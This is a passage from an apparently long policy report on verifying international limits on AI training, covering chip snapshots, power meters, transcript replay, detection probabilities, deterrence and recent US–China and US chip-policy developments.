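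According to the same analysis, governments could securely remove fast cables or limit connection speeds with a year's notice, but memory wipes might be impractical. Its author later became more optimistic about preparing such measures quickly. The prototypes in the analysis would probably not slow reinforcement learning much, because generating attempts requires little communication. If a run succeeded despite these restrictions, the Verifier would need other evidence to find out what the Prover had trained.

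### Direct evidence or independent evidence

Unlike power readings, snapshots record part of the model itself, so they can tie a chip to one training history. A shard contains billions of numbers, while five minutes of power readings at two per second contain only 600, and many different runs could produce a similar pattern. Checking rules on training data or methods therefore requires something like a snapshot. Snapshots also let inspectors sample a few chips without installing a device at every site.

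Off-chip devices can work even when the Verifier trusts neither the AI chip nor its maker, which matters most between the United States and China. A hidden backdoor can make a chip skip its snapshots, but the chip still needs power to train, and a meter outside the chip can measure that power. The devices can be simple enough for both sides to examine. They can also cover millions of chips already in use, and if someone finds a flaw in a meter, replacing it costs far less than replacing a $30,000 chip.

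Off-chip devices still need protection from the Prover, who could tamper with them, and from the Verifier, who could use them for spying. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated security hardware also has a poor track record. Precise measurements might require a device for every chip, and therefore millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Each kind of evidence could help where the other is weak:

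- **Missing snapshots.** Power meters could show how many chips were switched on, which the Verifier needs to know to notice that too few hashes have arrived. Baker and colleagues also suggest using them to help confirm that the required firmware ran without interruption.
- **Tampering that leaves no marks.** If a rack shows the rhythm of training but its chips have saved no snapshots, inspectors have a reason to examine those chips in a laboratory, even if the packaging looks intact.
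- **False alarms.** If a meter reacts to other work with a regular cycle, the snapshots can show what the chips had in memory.
- **False transcripts.** Baker and colleagues suggest that a replay should have to reproduce values recorded by the chip or by network taps. A transcript that matched the snapshot would then also have to match the recorded traffic. The length of the run provides a simpler check. If a transcript describes a one-week experiment but the meter recorded the same rhythm for 90 days, the transcript is probably false.

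Disguising a training run from a power meter takes extra computing, which makes the run easier to find through snapshots. The disguise that worked in the simulations needed at least 93% more computing in small-scale tests. A run that uses 93% more chip time leaves about 93% more snapshots. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding the run without the disguise, they would have about a 99% chance of finding it with the disguise.

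These benefits are greatest when the two systems do not share a weakness, but both still depend on the chip directory and on a neutral cluster for replay. For some time, off-chip monitoring may be the only technical option for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it might cover chips without built-in security, but it is not yet known whether it can do so in every case.

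## How much confidence the whole system could give

Inspectors pick a chip with evidence of a forbidden run with probability p, and a false transcript for that chip passes the Verifier's tests with probability δ₂, the false-accept rate. The chance of detection is therefore at least

p(1 − δ₂).

With p = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.05, the probability of catching a Prover that breaks the rule once is 0.855, so the Prover has about a one in seven chance of escaping.

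In the last lines of the appendix, Shavit gives a different expression, stating that once all checks have passed, the Verifier can be certain with probability at least 1 − p − δ₂ that no forbidden run took place. Elsewhere in the paper, p is the chance that inspectors find the run. With that meaning and the same numbers, the expression gives 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05, and more inspections would lower it further. The expression makes sense if p is instead the chance that inspectors miss the run, which gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.85. This is slightly below 0.855 because the subtraction double-counts the cases in which both checks fail.

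The 0.855 figure also requires Choi and colleagues' stricter definition of δ₂. Under the definition printed in Shavit's paper, the whole scheme would guarantee only 0.045.

In the example with 20 million chips and a limit of 10^26 FLOPs, inspectors find an average of 2.3 chips with evidence of the run. Because these chips all come from one run, the Prover would present the same false transcript for all of them, and it would probably pass or fail as a whole. It is therefore safer to rely on an overall confidence of 0.855 than on the 0.888 that would apply if each chip led to a separate test with its own 5% chance of error.

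### The Prover picks the easiest route

The figure of 0.9 assumes that inspectors recognise every tampered chip. If the Prover tampers with all the chips in the run and inspectors notice only half the time, the chance of detection falls to

1 − 0.1^0.5 ≈ 0.68.

The true figure is about 0.70, because a tampered chip is evidence even if it would not yet have saved a snapshot. No transcript is involved, so δ₂ does not affect the figure.

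A covert adversary can compare these risks before it starts. The table uses the same example and 15,300 samples a year, except where it gives another number.

| What the Prover does | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Leaves the chips alone and supplies a false transcript | 86% |
| Tampers with every chip, and inspectors recognise tampering half the time | 70% |
| The same, with 30,600 samples a year | 91% |
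| Tampers in a way that leaves no marks | None |
| Supplies a false transcript that always passes | None |
| Trains on chips missing from the chip directory | None |

A scheme designed for 90% therefore gives about 70% against a Prover that can tamper moderately well.

### Errors that more inspections cannot reduce

Sampling error shrinks quickly. Each additional 15,300 samples a year cuts the chance of missing every chip in the run to a tenth.

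Sampling more chips does not help if they all share a flaw, such as allowing tampering that leaves no marks. Extra replays also cannot catch a false transcript that always passes.

Let c be the probability that no such flaw exists and that the Prover has too few hidden chips for a large run. If any of these gaps would let the Prover escape with certainty, the chance of detection becomes c × p(1 − δ₂):

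| Samples a year | c = 100% | c = 80% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,300 | 86% | 68% | 43% |
| 30,600 | 94% | 75% | 47% |
| 45,900 | 95% | 76% | 47% |

With c at 50%, tripling the number of inspections raises the chance of detection by only four percentage points. Laboratory tests that justified raising c from 50% to 80% would add 25 points with no extra inspections. So once a Verifier can examine about 15,000 chips a year, it gains more from attacking its own firmware and transcript tests than from hiring inspectors.

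The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a flaw helps only a Prover that finds it. But c is also a judgement that can't be derived from the sampling formula. A statement such as "90% confidence" holds only if the untested premises are true.

### Which figures have evidence behind them

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking a chip with evidence | 90% | Calculated, for random picks from a complete directory |
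| World stock of AI chips | 20 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | Assumed, since no chip has the firmware |
| Chance of recognising a tampered chip | 50% | Assumed |
| False-accept rate | 5% | Assumed, since attack tests cover only small models |
| False-reject rate | 0.1% | Assumed, and lower than the highest rates in small experiments |
| Hidden share of computing power | 0.1% to 1.4% | The AI Futures Project's forecast for China |

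The most precise figure, 90%, is a calculation that doesn't measure how well the hardware or the transcript tests work. Experiments could replace several of the assumptions. For example, a laboratory could tamper with 50 chips, mix them with untouched ones and give them all to inspectors. If the inspectors recognised all 50, they could be 95% confident of recognising at least 94% of chips altered in the same way. This result would not apply to methods the laboratory had not tried.

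Shavit suggested in 2023 that willing companies practise physical inspections with governments and nonprofits, mainly to develop good procedures and estimate costs. These exercises could also measure how often inspectors overlook tampering.

### Honest cases that fail

With about 15,000 sampled chips a year, even a test that wrongly rejects only one honest case in 1,000 would produce about 15 false alarms a year. If the error rate applies to each snapshot instead of each chip, the number is about 46.

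False alarms would outnumber real violations. A forbidden run at the limit adds about two failed cases to the 15 false ones, so even in a year with a violation, only about one failed case in eight would be genuine.

Shavit therefore has a failed check lead to an investigation, not a verdict. It could proceed roughly as follows:

1. The neutral cluster repeats the same segment. If random errors caused the failures and strike each replay independently, an honest case would fail twice only about once in 67 years.
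2. The cluster repeats the segment on the Prover's type of chip, with the same software and the same division of work. This can resolve mismatches that would otherwise recur on every attempt.
3. The Verifier tests other segments of the run and other snapshots from the same chip. A transcript of the wrong run should fail again and again, while a faulty chip or a damaged file should affect only part of the record.
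4. Inspectors examine more of the chips that supposedly took part, and compare the transcript with power or network records if these exist.

Second attempts also help a cheat. If a false transcript has an independent 5% chance of passing each time, two attempts raise that to 9.75%, and the overall detection probability drops from 0.855 to 0.81. The Verifier can limit this by testing new segments as well and requiring them all to pass.

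A missing file is harder to resolve because there is nothing to repeat. If drive failures destroyed one stored shard in 10,000, inspectors would find four or five missing a year among 46,000 snapshots. Under the rules, a missing shard counts as a refusal to cooperate, so an honest Prover would want a second copy on another drive. The extra storage would cost little.

Some cases may remain unresolved. The Verifier must then either accuse a Prover that may be honest or let the case go. An accusation could end an international agreement. If the Verifier lets the case go, other Provers may conclude that they too could fail a check without consequences.

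According to *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. The article imagines a US–China agreement in which a joint technical body would request further access when evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would settle beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. For snapshots, they might agree that one unexplained failure leads to extra inspections and that several from the same run count as a violation.

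### What a clean record means

The detection probability is the chance of catching a Prover that cheats. The probability that a Prover with a clean record has complied depends on both that chance and how likely cheating seemed beforehand.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will carry out a forbidden run this year. If inspections that would catch such a run 85.5% of the time find nothing, the government's estimate falls to 3.5%. If the detection probability is only 43%, the estimate falls to 12.5%. A government that started at 50% would still see a 13% chance of cheating with the higher detection probability and a 36% chance with the lower one. The same inspection results can therefore satisfy one government without convincing a more suspicious one.

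### How much detection deters

Whether the risk of detection deters a Prover depends on the penalty. Let G be the value of the model to the Prover, L the loss it suffers if the Verifier catches it, and d its own estimate of the chance of being caught. In the simplest case, cheating does not pay if

d × L > G.

The loss has to be at least 1.2 times the gain at a detection probability of 0.855, 1.4 times at 0.7, and 2.3 times at 0.43. A company that expects to earn $1 billion from a forbidden model should therefore face a loss of more than $2.3 billion under the weakest of these systems. A government could make up for imperfect detection by imposing heavier penalties of this size on a domestic company, through fines and the loss of contracts or licences.

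The penalty for cheating is harder to raise in an agreement between states. The other side's strongest response may be to leave the agreement and resume large training runs, which hurts the cheater only if the other side can still catch up. If a government expects its model to bring a lasting military or economic lead, there may be no realistic penalty large enough to deter it.

Deterrence also depends on what the Prover believes. A Prover that is unsure whether tampering would leave visible marks may hold back even if inspectors would miss the tampering. One that has privately tested a flaw and found it can exploit it reliably will estimate that d is close to zero, so the size of the penalty will hardly matter.

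Repeated cheating is more likely to be caught, but only if inspectors' errors are independent from one run to the next. In that case, inspectors with a 70% chance of catching each forbidden run would catch at least one of three 97% of the time. If they missed one run because of a flaw common to all three, they would miss the other two as well.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

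According to War on the Rocks, both numbers reflected political judgements rather than technical calculations. Each government had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, given that inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that required intrusive inspections.

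A government would still have to judge how much confidence it should want, because a formula for sampling chips only gives the number of samples needed to reach a chosen level, such as 90% or 99%.

War on the Rocks mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Better AI analysis helps the Verifier detect violations but also lets it infer more from harmless data. For example, patterns of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is, and a rival could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and power use. The rival could also store the data and reanalyse them years later with better systems.

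For snapshots, the argument applies less to sampling error than to shared flaws. Doubling the number of samples roughly doubles how many chips inspectors examine and how many confidential records enter the neutral cluster, but it is worthwhile because it cuts the chance of missing a run at the 10^26 limit from 10% to 1%. To rule out shared flaws, the Verifier needs access to more sensitive material, such as the firmware's source code, the chip's design and chips that it may take apart. Shared flaws matter most, so the conflict between assurance and secrecy is most severe where the scheme most needs improvement.

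A War on the Rocks article calls for monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Hashes and isolated clusters are attempts to do this. According to the article, whether such a separation can work against a state is conjecture.

### When modest confidence may be enough

A ban on dangerous models may need very reliable detection, because a single missed run could defeat its purpose. An agreement meant to give warning can work with less reliable detection. For example, the agreement described in War on the Rocks allows large runs but requires the two countries to declare them in advance. Each country could continue its own development and would be less likely to be surprised by the other's.

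This bargain is plausible only if both sides expect AI development to continue and neither believes that a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. Both must also care more about avoiding an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise than about secrecy. A country that is ahead and expects to stay ahead has little reason to take part.

Warnings are useful only if they arrive in time. In the example, inspectors have only a 54% chance of finding a run that is already over the limit in the first monthly round of inspections, and a 78% chance of finding it by the end of the second.

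Demanding the highest possible confidence could also be a mistake. Shavit cites arms control research suggesting that the strictest verification measures may make states less likely to comply. A system that gives 70% confidence and is accepted by both sides would then be worth more than one designed to give 99% that neither side adopts.

Amodo recommends combining technical verification with intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits. If those three sources together had an independent 50% chance of exposing a forbidden run, they would raise the overall chance of detection from 43% to 71%.

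### How long it would take

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long it would take to design and introduce various verification measures. These are the ones most relevant to snapshots:

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Registry of training transcripts | Under 1 year |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |
| Re-running parts of declared training runs | 1–5 years |
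| Separate secure processor that monitors the AI chip | 2–5 years |

The last measure would use a small, separate processor instead of building the security into the AI chip. The processor would sit beside the chip in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it, and could save copies of the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. This would allow snapshots on chips that lack secure firmware, but both sides would have to trust the extra processor.

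The estimates assume political support comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. Governments have not shown that kind of support in the two years since the estimates were made, so the end of the range is not two years closer.

Ansari gives a longer timetable for the on-chip mechanisms that treaties need most: 18 months to four years of research and development, then another four years before enough chips have them. If full-scale work had begun when that paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips may not last much longer than that.

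Adoption could be faster if chip production keeps growing at its recent pace, because new chips would soon make up most of the total. That assumes every chipmaker takes part.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, gives a more optimistic assessment of verification in general. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. This is consistent with the estimates for on-chip mechanisms because some agreements could rely on existing hardware.

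### Who would have to act

Chipmakers would have to write and sign the firmware, and improve the hardware that protects it. Shavit expected chipmakers to benefit, because governments might lift sales bans if they could verify how buyers used the chips. Governments would have to track chips, train inspectors and agree on a neutral cluster. Meanwhile, AI companies could start recording their large runs and publish hashes of the transcripts. This would show whether the record-keeping works, though it would not rule out secret runs.

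As of early December 2026, US policy is moving towards tracking chips and restricting sales. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed. The act would accept inventory monitoring of exported chips as an alternative to location tracking. Another measure in the package would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

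The Chip Security Act could help build a chip directory, but its inspections may be weaker than the snapshot scheme needs. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lists "periodic" audits as one of several acceptable methods and does not require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman points out that an owner could remove incriminating objects before a predictable visit.

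Chipmakers can change their position under pressure. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might be infeasible. Eastland reports that on November 30, Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-location software, which the US government could use in audits. The announcement did not cover what customers train on the chips.

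### Agreements without verification

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to inspect each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel the two countries agreed to in September include no means of verification or enforcement. It compares them to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was meant to prevent misunderstandings, not to limit weapons.

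In November, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Snapshots would be of little use for monitoring this agreement, because they record how a model was trained and not who makes decisions with it.

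Researchers have proposed more demanding plans. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that relies on physical inspections and would add on-chip mechanisms as those mature. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and propose reaching it in stages. A year later, Shih and colleagues described three complementary approaches to US–China verification, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They concluded that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and talks with governments and industry.

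In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded by recommending that the government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support developing verification technology now, though they are unsure whether slowing AI research would do more good than harm.

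Several AI companies have also agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor for the safety of their models by December 31, 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Such an auditor could ask for training records but, like the auditors in Illinois, would depend on the company to disclose every run. None of these bills and agreements requires chips to save weight snapshots or companies to keep training transcripts for inspectors.
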